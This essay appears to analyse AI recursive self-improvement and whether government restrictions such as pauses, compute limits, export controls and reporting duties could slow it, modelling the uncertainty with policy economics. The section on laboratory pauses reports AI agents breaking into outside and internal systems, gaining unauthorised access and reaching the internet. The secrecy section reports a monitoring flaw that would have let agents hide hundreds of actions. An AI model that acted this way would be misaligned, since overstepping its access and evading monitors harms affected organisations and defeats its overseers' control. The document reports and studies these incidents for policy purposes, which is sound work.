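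Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The simpler version has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it did. Neither version uses real figures for research computing. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for the same company and year that experiments used 90% of research and development computing and final training runs 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could badly distort the second version.

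Davidson and Houlden take a middle position by assuming an elasticity of one, which means multiplying the returns by the weight of thinking in research. If thinking and computing had equal weight, raw returns of 2 would become 1.

### Tasks that still need people

The formula also assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption by dividing research into tasks, some of which only people can do. Progress then accelerates by itself only if both AI's efficiency on tasks it can already do and the share of tasks it can do increase fast enough.

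If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. If AI does half of the work, then under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one research task can make up for another, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output to only about six times what people achieve alone. If tasks could not make up for each other at all, output would at most double. If only the share of automated tasks rises, a fixed stock of chips must cover more work, and the number of AI researchers does not grow.

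To measure the second condition, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes with 50% success, based on how long a skilled person takes. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Combining this with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, well above the required value of 1, but the 95% range is 0.60 to 8.22.

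Efficiency, with returns of 1.07, is therefore the more likely constraint. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published estimates. The lower of the two returns in each draw had a median of 0.99, which is very close to a ρ of one. His model leaves out experiments, so it does not address the objection about chips. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing what to research, which would strengthen the feedback.

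### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The estimates of returns mostly describe a future in which AI has taken over research, but Cunningham and colleagues study the present, in which people still do much of the work. They follow the loop from better algorithms to more capable AI, to more research, and back to better algorithms. If one round produces a larger percentage gain than the one before, acceleration sustains itself.

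For the first link they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points. For the last link they assume returns of one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. There is almost no data on the middle link, from AI capability to research output, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. One additional point on the index would need to make research 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

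A rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI clearly sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimate their gains, which would make the true figure lower. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

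The strength of the whole loop, about 0.56, replaces the returns in the formula, so ρ is 0.74 when β = 1. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give a ρ of about 0.55 to 0.6.

A higher estimate of AI progress could reverse the conclusion. The threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole process of developing AI. With the tenfold figure, if research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, the fourfold gain would exceed it, and ρ would be about 1.13. A faster rise in research effort would have the opposite effect. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress did not speed up to match, the returns would be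 lower than one.

The 9% is also an average over a period when the gains were probably increasing. Cunningham and colleagues cite this trend when they say the loop might soon sustain itself.

Even if ρ rises above one, it might not stay there. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the computing power for training, and AI can improve only one of them. Perfecting that step would at most double overall efficiency, and further progress would then depend on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. During a spurt, ρ would be above one, and a government might mistake the spurt for the beginning of an explosion.

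Revenue could strengthen the loop, because more capable AI earns more money to spend on chips and data. To account for several inputs growing together, Cunningham and colleagues put the strengths of all the connections in a matrix and use its dominant eigenvalue as a single measure of how strongly the whole system reinforces itself. As with ρ, the dividing line is one. They could not estimate the eigenvalue because that would take five more measurements, and there is little evidence for several of them. They expect the revenue loop to be slower than the software loop. Every value of ρ given here leaves it out and is in that respect too low.

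### Readings of the present gap

Evidence about the current pace of progress is more plentiful, but it measures many different things.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by staff time, and Anthropic's own models rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Tadepalli notes that the company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check individual tasks.

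AI's share of the work also does not measure how much it speeds the work up. Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up in its overall progress, even though AI leads a quarter of the research. This is consistent with Tadepalli's model, in which AI doing 26% of the work instantly and without help would raise research output at most 2.2-fold, or 1.35-fold if more output on one task could not make up for less on another. Claude still worked under human supervision, so the true gain should be smaller. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate is therefore near the top of what Tadepalli's model allows for August, although Claude's share may have risen by the autumn.

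OpenAI announced in September 2026 that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A company could reach this level of ability whether progress was fast or slow.

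Outsiders can test such abilities on a small scale. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking a publicly available AI, in one short prompt, to train a language model from scratch. The AI did so without help, then tried out improvements with some success. The resulting model was poor, partly because an ordinary user gets little computing power. Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, thinks there is less direct evidence for recursive self-improvement than for AI's risks to cybersecurity, and that the process may fizzle out.

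Reports from inside AI companies tend to give high estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. According to Anthropic, its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code need not mean more research. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. That result is now old, but it is a reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

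METR's time horizons do not depend on anyone's self-assessment, and they show a clear acceleration, from a doubling every 196 days over 2019–2025 to one every 131 days since 2023. More computing power explains some of that acceleration. The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the best models had already reached that level, so the horizons might not show it if progress sped up again.

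Epoch AI's index, by contrast, shows steady growth. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fits the trend, scoring 167 that month against 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, 14 or 15 points a year corresponds to nearly a tenfold annual gain in algorithms and computing power combined, so steady growth on the index is already very fast progress. Steady growth could also hide a change in its source, if AI assistance grew while growth in computing power slowed. The index also covers broad abilities, whereas AI might get much better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly elsewhere.

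None of these readings measures the pace that safeguards can match, so none of them is a reading of the gap itself.

### Unknowns about the gap and unknowns about ρ

The gap today depends on the current speed-up, how much of it comes from AI, and how fast safeguards can improve. ρ depends on the returns to software research, how fast ideas get harder to find, whether limited chip supply can slow research, how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, and how much further software can improve. A laboratory's reported speed-up is weak evidence about any of these factors, because a doubling of pace could be followed by either further acceleration or a slowdown.

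Part of the effect of full automation would be on the gap. Davidson and Houlden estimate that automating all AI research would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. If the jump is eightfold, the returns are 0.8 and β = 1, the pace would then fall by 13% with each doubling of efficiency. It would take 15 doublings, a gain of more than 30,000-fold, to return to its level before automation. A government could therefore face a very large gap even if ρ were below one.

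Better data would especially help in estimating ρ. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public figures for spending on AI labour in research. Reporting requirements could fill some of these gaps, and would be most useful if they covered spending and results as well as the share of work AI performs.

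For now, the evidence is consistent with ρ being above or below one. While people still do much of the research, ρ is probably below one, though a plausible change to a single input would put it above. If AI took over the research, most central estimates of the returns would put ρ slightly above one, but a binding shortage of chips would push it down towards 0.5. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, at least at first, and they stress that much of their analysis is guesswork.

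Few of these possibilities would keep the gap roughly constant over time, although their average would be close to one, which suggests that it would stay that way. At β = 1, a gap of 10 left alone for ten doublings would shrink to 2.5 if returns were 0.8 and grow to 40 if they were 1.2, even if safeguards sped up or slowed down in proportion to AI progress.

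## How well government restrictions would work

A government that knew ρ would still need to know k, how much of the gap one unit of restriction closes on average. Central bankers estimate their version of k from decades of interest-rate changes. Governments have hardly tried to slow AI research, so the evidence on k is indirect. It comes from two leading laboratories' pauses of some of their own work in 2026, years of US limits on chip sales to China, and estimates of how quickly better software makes up for missing hardware.

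### The powers governments have

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Binding, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessment and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Binding, with civil penalties | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
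| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, effective 1 January 2027 | Binding, with civil penalties | Largely the same as California |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditors, a board committee |
| US chip export controls | Since 2022, latest rule 16 November 2026 | Binding on sellers | Licences for selling advanced chips to China |
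| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress 23 July 2026 | A bill only | Risk plans, incident reports, outside review |

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers over AI developers. It can demand information, evaluate a model and have a risky one restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. But the AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so a laboratory could use an unreleased model to speed up its own work and face few obligations under the Act.

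The California and New York laws are beginning to serve as a national standard for catastrophic risks, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace all three with federal rules. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, has since reworked it to override only weaker state laws and to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, but Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will control them from January.

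The White House has preferred voluntary commitments from companies to legal restrictions. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed its AI Responsibility Accord and acknowledged that the accord's measures might later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a June order had already set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, and that a new federal task force, created on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

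Apart from export controls, which affect foreign laboratories through their chips, none of these instruments lets a government tell a laboratory to slow its research. They are at the low end of u. On 3 September, two American lawmakers introduced a bill to pause AI development, the first of its kind, but Semafor called it largely symbolic.

### What happened when laboratories paused

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into OpenAI's own research systems. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside evaluator's faulty setup had connected the models to the internet. In August AISI reported another incident from its own testing. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped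 some work.

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI announced the pauses |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models, after an agent reached the internet in September | 11 days, to 1 October |

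(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.)

These pauses were narrow. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and customer products (Fortune, 2026). Nolan (2026), also at Fortune, writes that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause covered only training in the riskier environments, along with outside cybersecurity tests and, briefly, Anthropic's own. It adds that most reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September.

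OpenAI measured one effect of restricting its newest model, Astra. On 7 August it found early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, meaning roughly that it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. The company allowed Astra to run only in its most secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power given to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the amount given to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

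These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the computing power in OpenAI's comparison. The total fell by about 2%, but it would have fallen by about 15% if nobody had redirected the chips. So the restriction had only about 15% of the effect on total computing that it would have had without that redirection, but it had its full effect on the model that worried the company. A government that wants to slow AI research as a whole would use the effect on total computing as its guide to k, while one that fears a particular dangerous model could use the effect on that model.

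The first figure is still weak evidence. It comes from one week at one company, which chose the restriction and did the measuring, and other models might have received more computing power that week anyway. It also counts chips, which are only an input to progress. On 20 July, OpenAI took a broader step and shut down the service its training ran on. This caused computing for reinforcement learning to fall sharply while teams rebuilt their work, which fits the same explanation, since researchers had less to switch to.

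OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. The company links this partly to its coding agents and notes that its supply of chips has grown. OpenAI may still have lost important work, since its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra's successors will arrive a day or a month later than planned.

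Some of the losses from restrictions are permanent. OpenAI now watches its models' activity with automated monitors, which use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. If a law required such monitoring everywhere, the same chips would do about a sixth less of the monitored work. If computing power tripled each year, two months of growth would make up for the loss.

Such a law could still have a large k, because the gap also depends on safeguards. While training was stopped in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as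 saying that the agents had reached the live internet. The eleven-day pause may have slowed AI progress only a little while doing more to raise the pace that safeguards can match.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a similar point about pauses in general. She argues that pacing means laboratories taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, voluntarily or not, and has little to do with a fixed delay. Axios, which reports her view in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), expects market pressure to affect how long voluntary restraint lasts. A legal requirement would not depend on the market, but it would also apply to companies less willing to comply than OpenAI was in August.

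### Chip controls and Chinese developers

US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, are the longest experiment with restricting AI computing. The results are hard to interpret because the written rules are a poor guide to how many chips Chinese developers have.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The government had thus loosened its restriction substantially, but none of these chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

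Chinese developers could still rent, in data centres abroad, chips that they could not buy. The Commerce Department addressed this in an interim rule on 16 November. A week later it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company it had investigated for suspected smuggling, to its Entity List of foreign firms subject to special licensing requirements. Anyone estimating k from the progress of Chinese laboratories would first have to find out how strong the restriction had been in practice.

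The best-known case offers evidence both for and against export controls. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had made slower in some respects to comply with the first export rules. Critics of the controls argued that DeepSeek had done well with worse hardware. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the ban on advanced chips held the company back more than money did. Both could be right if the shortage slowed DeepSeek and also pushed it towards efficient methods. DeepSeek published those methods, so its American competitors could use them on far more chips.

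If a control slows one developer but speeds up others by encouraging inventions that spread, it slows worldwide progress less than it slows that developer. It could in principle speed up worldwide progress, which would make k negative.

### How better algorithms erode a limit on computing

A government could also limit the computing power of its own laboratories. The effect would depend on how quickly those laboratories learned to do more with the same chips, and estimates of that rate range from about threefold to about 60-fold a year.

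Suppose a laboratory's computing power would otherwise triple every year, and a government freezes it at today's level. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the laboratory's effective computing power, which is the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them, still grows. The table shows the effect of the freeze. The last column shows how long algorithms would take to make up for a one-off cut of nine-tenths of the chips.

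| Algorithmic gain per year | Yearly growth without the freeze | Yearly growth with it | Share of growth removed (logarithmic scale) | Time to make up for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 3-fold | 50% | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 30-fold | 10-fold | 32% | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 180-fold | 60-fold | 21% | 7 months |

To hold effective computing constant, a government would have to lower its computing limit each year by the same factor as algorithms improved. After two years, the limit would be a ninth of its original level if progress were threefold a year, and 1/3,600 if it were 60-fold. A limit that low would apply to far more organisations than the few companies that train the largest models today, and inspectors would have to find them.

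The highest estimates probably exaggerate the problem. They measure how much less computing later developers need to match a level that someone has already reached, and those developers can study the leader's published methods and train on its model's answers. Leading laboratories have nobody ahead of them to copy, so a limit on them should erode more slowly than 60-fold progress implies.

Limits on chips might also slow the search for better algorithms. In the second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, laboratories cannot replace large experiments with more researchers. If that estimate is right, the freeze could eventually remove nearly all the growth.

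The same freeze could therefore prevent anywhere from about a fifth of the growth to nearly all of it. If a government gave even odds to effects of 0.2 and 1, the average would be 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.4, and Brainard's formula would set the restriction at about 69% of the certainty benchmark. This attenuation is moderate for a coefficient known only to within a factor of five. The calculation assumes that a limit cannot make matters worse.

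### When restricted work moves elsewhere

Customers, researchers and investment may move to laboratories abroad if one country restricts its own. Whether this makes the restriction counterproductive depends on how much of the restricted work moves, and how much each unit of it widens the gap abroad compared with at home. If half the work moves and is equally risky there, the restriction is half as effective as it looks. If half moves to developers whose safeguards are so poor that each unit widens the gap twice as much, the restriction has no net effect. If more work moves, or each unit widens the gap even more, the restriction widens the gap overall.

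In August, OpenAI moved 85% of its displaced computing to other uses within a week, which shows how readily work moves within a company. But it moved to models that OpenAI considered less dangerous. Between countries, the evidence is mostly about whether leaders are willing to slow AI development. Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reports that when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked AI companies to slow down, neither President Trump nor the heads of Nvidia and Meta accepted the idea.

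In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states want AI for military dominance and that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change this. They think a state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by striking its data centres.

If rivals race regardless, a government that restricts its own laboratories gives them the lead. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a bid for dominance provokes sabotage, a rival that used another country's restraint to pull ahead would risk sabotage itself, and might not get very far.

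Rivals also need chips to take on the work, and most of them already use all they have. An American limit would not send American chips to China unless companies sold or rented them there, which the export rules are supposed to prevent. And if followers save most of their computing by learning from leaders, slowing the leaders would slow the followers too. I expect leakage between countries to be well below the 85% that OpenAI saw between its own models. The larger worry is that the work would move to places with worse safeguards, and nobody has measured how much worse they would be.

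### Secrecy

A restriction that depends on what a company knows or discloses gives the company a reason to know or disclose less. If a rule applied once AI did half of a laboratory's research, managers would have an incentive to stop measuring that share, or to measure it in a way that kept it below half. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale encourage companies to keep their best models for internal use. That would be a poor outcome, because self-acceleration happens when companies use their models internally for AI research.

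There is some evidence that activity inside a company can escape notice even when the company wants scrutiny. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring with the company's cooperation and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could conceal its activity much more effectively.

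However, OpenAI published its figures on research acceleration without any legal duty to do so, and it argues that it and other companies should have to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. A company that already reports has an interest in making its competitors report too. Laboratories that hide their methods from regulators also hide them from each other, so ideas spread more slowly, which supporters of restrictions might welcome. Secrecy therefore mainly reduces what the government knows about x and ρ, and it could either widen or narrow the gap.

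### Chips and ideas saved up during a pause

During a pause in training, chipmakers still deliver chips and researchers develop new ideas. When the pause ends, a laboratory could use all the accumulated chips and ideas at once. AI researchers call this accumulation an overhang.

An example shows when this would defeat the purpose. Suppose AI progress runs at 10 a quarter and safeguards can match 5, so the gap is 5 in every quarter and the year's loss is 4 × 25 = 100. Now suppose the government stops progress for three quarters and allows it again in the fourth, when some of the missing 30 comes back at once. Suppose also that safeguard work done during the pause is still useful afterwards, so that in the fourth quarter safeguards can match 20. (The example leaves out the cost of going without better AI during the pause.)

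| Share of missed progress that returns at once | Progress in the fourth quarter | Gap | Loss for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | None | 0 |
| Half | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Two-thirds | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 40 | 20 | 400 |

The pause helps if less than two-thirds of the delayed progress happens immediately after it ends. If the safeguard work does not carry over because the new models are too different from the old ones, that threshold falls to one-sixth. A squared loss penalizes one large jump more than several smaller steps with the same total, so a pause can be harmful even if it does not increase total progress over the year.

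The laboratories' pauses were too short to reveal the share. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, only weeks after a pause that covered some of the model's training (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026), but most of the work on it was presumably complete by July. The repairs OpenAI made in September suggest that at least some safeguard work carries over.

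One argument against a large overhang is that researchers who cannot train large models cannot find out which of their ideas work at scale, so they accumulate only untested guesses. Another is that a long pause would reduce demand for chips, so manufacturers would build fewer. Neither argument applies to a pause that stops only the final training of new products, because chip production and experiments would continue much as before.

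### Hurrying ahead of a rule

Developers who expect a restriction next year have a reason to finish their work this year. A convincing promise of strict rules strengthens that incentive, even though it corrects the bias Dupraz and colleagues describe, which came from firms expecting too weak a response.

In 2023, as Washington prepared to tighten its export rules, Chinese internet companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The AI Act gives developers a similar incentive to act early, because those that put a general-purpose model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. American developers can now see several rules coming, including New York's law in January and whatever the new Congress passes.

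AI companies that expect restrictions have an incentive to speed up before the rules take effect, but it is unclear how much faster they could go. Although chip buyers can order earlier, the leading laboratories were already competing as hard as their chips and staff allowed. Expecting strict rules could also slow them, since a data centre takes years to earn back its cost and investors may not fund one that the law could leave idle. Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to rush by applying a rule to existing models as well as new ones, or by announcing it shortly before it takes effect, though short notice gives companies less time to comply properly.

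### Where a negative effect is possible

Putting the routes together gives a rough judgement for each kind of instrument.

| Instrument | Likely direct effect | How it could backfire | Can a negative effect be ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Very small | Companies measure less, or publish figures that spur rivals on | Nearly, if the law specifies what to measure and the details stay confidential |
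| Audits and required monitoring | Small slowdown, better safeguards | Riskier work moves to companies outside the rules | Probably, if the rules cover all leading laboratories in the country |
| Export controls | Slower progress in China, by a disputed amount | Substitutes and efficient methods that spread | No |
| Limit on computing power in one country | Between a fifth and nearly all of the growth | Work moves abroad, developers hurry beforehand | No |
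| Pause in one country | Large while it lasts | The same, and an overhang afterwards | No |
| Pause that the leading countries agree on | Large while it lasts | Secret work, an overhang afterwards | No, but less likely |

The worst plausible harm from reporting duties is also small. A company that must report its spending on AI labour, and the results it gets, loses some staff time and perhaps a little privacy. Publishing the figures might encourage a competitor, but that competitor could already react to the figures OpenAI and Anthropic release voluntarily. Reporting does little harm because it is a weak measure, and for the same reason it closes almost none of the gap by itself.

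Any instrument strong enough to slow research substantially could have a negative effect, though the evidence doesn't make this likely. Under the minimax rule, that possibility is enough to mean governments should do nothing, as in the earlier example where the effect could fall just below zero. Under the expected-loss rule, they should only weaken their response. An agreement between governments would change these conclusions more than a better estimate of k would, because it would block the most plausible way for a restriction to do harm.

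## One model with both unknowns

A government facing AI self-acceleration is uncertain about both ρ and k. Uncertainty about ρ usually strengthens the best response, while uncertainty about k usually weakens it. The earlier examples varied one while holding the other fixed, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

Suppose the government acts only once. Without a restriction, today's gap x would become ρx in the next period. The restriction closes an uncertain amount, (effect) × u, where the effect has average k and variance σ². The remaining gap then multiplies by ρ every period, and the government adds up the squared gaps over T periods. Each later gap is the first one times a power of ρ, so the total loss is

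S(ρ) × (ρx − effect × u)², with S(ρ) = 1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ^(2(T−1))

S(ρ) is the total harm over T periods from leaving a gap of 1 in the first. If ρ and the effect are unrelated, and E stands for an average over the possible values, the expected loss is

E(ρ²S)x² − 2E(ρS)kxu + E(S)(k² + σ²)u²

Setting its rate of change to zero gives

u/x = [E(ρS)/E(S)] × [k/(k² + σ²)]

The first factor is an average of ρ that weights each possible value by its S. When T is above 1, a larger ρ has a larger S, so this average exceeds the unweighted one and amplifies the response. The second factor is Brainard's, and it attenuates the response.

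### Which effect is larger

Suppose ρ is 0.8 or 1.6 with equal probability. The published estimates of feedback do not rule out either value. Let k = 1 and σ = 0.5, so that one unit of restriction closes 0.5 or 1.5 units of the gap. The average ρ is 1.2, so the certainty benchmark for a gap of 10 is a restriction of 12 at every horizon.

| Periods T | Expected loss, effect known | Expected loss, effect uncertain | Minimax, effect known | Minimax, effect between 0.5 and 1.5 |
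|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 12.6 | 14.7 | 16.0 |

With both unknowns in the model, the response under the expected-loss rule starts 20% below the benchmark and rises above it in the fourth period. Brainard's factor lowers the response by 20% at every horizon, while the feedback factor has no effect at T = 1 and raises it by 31% at T = 5.

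The two effects nearly cancel. A government that ignored both uncertainties and chose 12 would raise its expected loss by less than 1% at T = 5, but by 16% at T = 1.

Amplification is also limited, because the weighted average of ρ cannot exceed 1.6, a third above the plain average, however long the horizon. If Brainard's factor is below three-quarters (σ above 0.58 when k = 1), the response stays below the benchmark at every horizon. The rough guess for a freeze on computing power gave a factor of 0.69, so a government relying on it would never go above 92% of the benchmark in this example.

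### Why the growing case dominates

Over five periods, S is 2.5 when ρ is 0.8 and 69.8 when ρ is 1.6. The expected-loss rule therefore behaves as if the odds were 97 to 3 in favour of the higher value, although the government considers the two values equally likely.

Suppose the restriction's effect is known and the government chooses a restriction of 12. If ρ is 0.8, the restriction is too tight by 4, but the error fades to 1.6 by the fifth period and the total loss is 40. If ρ is 1.6, AI is ahead of the safeguards by 4, the gap grows to 26 by the fifth period, and the total loss is 1,117. A restriction of 15.7 gives a loss of 148 if ρ is 0.8 and 5 if ρ is 1.6. The minimax restriction is 14.7, which gives a loss of 112 in both cases.

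The expected-loss rule gives a stronger response than the benchmark even when the higher value of ρ is unlikely. If ρ = 1.6 has a 10% chance, the benchmark falls to 8.8, but the expected-loss rule still gives 14.1. At a 1% chance, the figures are 8.1 and 9.8 respectively. Svensson's complaint about robust control, that unlikely models can dominate it, also applies to the expected-loss rule when gaps compound. Minimax gives 14.7 whatever the probabilities, and the expected-loss rule gives a stronger response than minimax once the chance of the higher value exceeds about 16%.

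The ranking changes when the effect is also uncertain. From the third period on, both of the worst cases for minimax have ρ = 1.6, one with a weak effect and the other with a strong one. Minimax balances the losses in these two cases, gives no weight to the possibility that the gap fades, and sets the restriction at 16, which would close the gap exactly if ρ were 1.6 and the effect average. The expected-loss rule also gives more weight to ρ = 1.6, but it reduces the restriction by a fifth because the effect is uncertain. The minimax restriction is 16 only because the effect is certain to be positive. If the effect could be negative, minimax would choose no restriction at any horizon.

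### What later correction changes

T can also stand for the time until the government can act again. At T = 1 the government deals with whatever remains before it compounds, so a miss does the same damage whether ρ is 0.8 or 1.6. Because S is 1 in both cases, the weighted average equals the plain one and only Brainard's factor is left. The ability to correct therefore removes the amplification.

In practice, corrections are imperfect. Suppose the government can act every period and learns ρ after the first, but cannot predict whether each new restriction will have an effect of 0.5 or 1.5. Part of every gap then carries forward, and that part does more harm when ρ is high. The best first restriction is 10.5, above 9.6 but still below 12.

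Much therefore depends on how quickly a government can tighten its rules. An agency with standing authority to adjust a limit every few months is close to T = 1. A legislature that needs years to pass or amend a law is closer to T = 5, if the gap compounds yearly. Brandao-Marques and colleagues based their warning about interest rates on the same kind of delay.

A government may also be able to correct its policy in only one direction. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), economists at MIT, assume that nobody can undo research, just as nobody can unlearn how to build a bomb. A government can lift a restriction, however. Suppose it can remove an excessive restriction after one period but cannot tighten a weak one during any of the five periods. The best restriction is then 27, more than twice the benchmark, because an excessive restriction does harm for only one period,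 while a weak one does harm that grows over all five. This is the model's strongest case for amplification, and it requires rules that are easy to repeal and hard to strengthen. Laws are often harder to repeal than to strengthen, since agencies and incumbent companies can come to depend on them.

The government could instead wait one period, see whether the gap grows, and then act once. If the effect of the restriction is known, waiting has an expected loss of 160, against 77 for acting immediately. If the effect is uncertain, the losses are nearly equal, at 1,932 for waiting and 1,865 for acting immediately. Both are large mostly because a restriction chosen only once may turn out weak while the gap is growing, and learning ρ does not help much with that.

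People who follow worst-case rules can learn badly from evidence. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) compares two such rules for an investor who does not know the average return on an asset. Under minimax, she always assumes the possible return closest to zero and ignores the returns she sees. Under minimax regret, which goes back to Savage, she minimises the largest shortfall from what the best choice would have achieved. She then responds to evidence, but she commits too firmly to the average return she observes at first and fails to adapt when it changes. A government could make the same mistake if it watched AI progress for two quiet years, concluded that ρ was below one, and then failed to adapt when growth sped up.

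Barlevy notes that economists know little about how minimax regret performs when a policymaker is trying to hit a target. In this model, minimax regret gives the same answers as minimax when the effect is known, because the best choice for each ρ has zero loss, so regret equals loss.

### When the choice is all or nothing

Some measures are all-or-nothing. For example, a government can halt the training of large models or allow it, but a partial halt may not be enforceable. Attenuation cannot reduce the size of such a measure, so it instead affects whether the government uses it.

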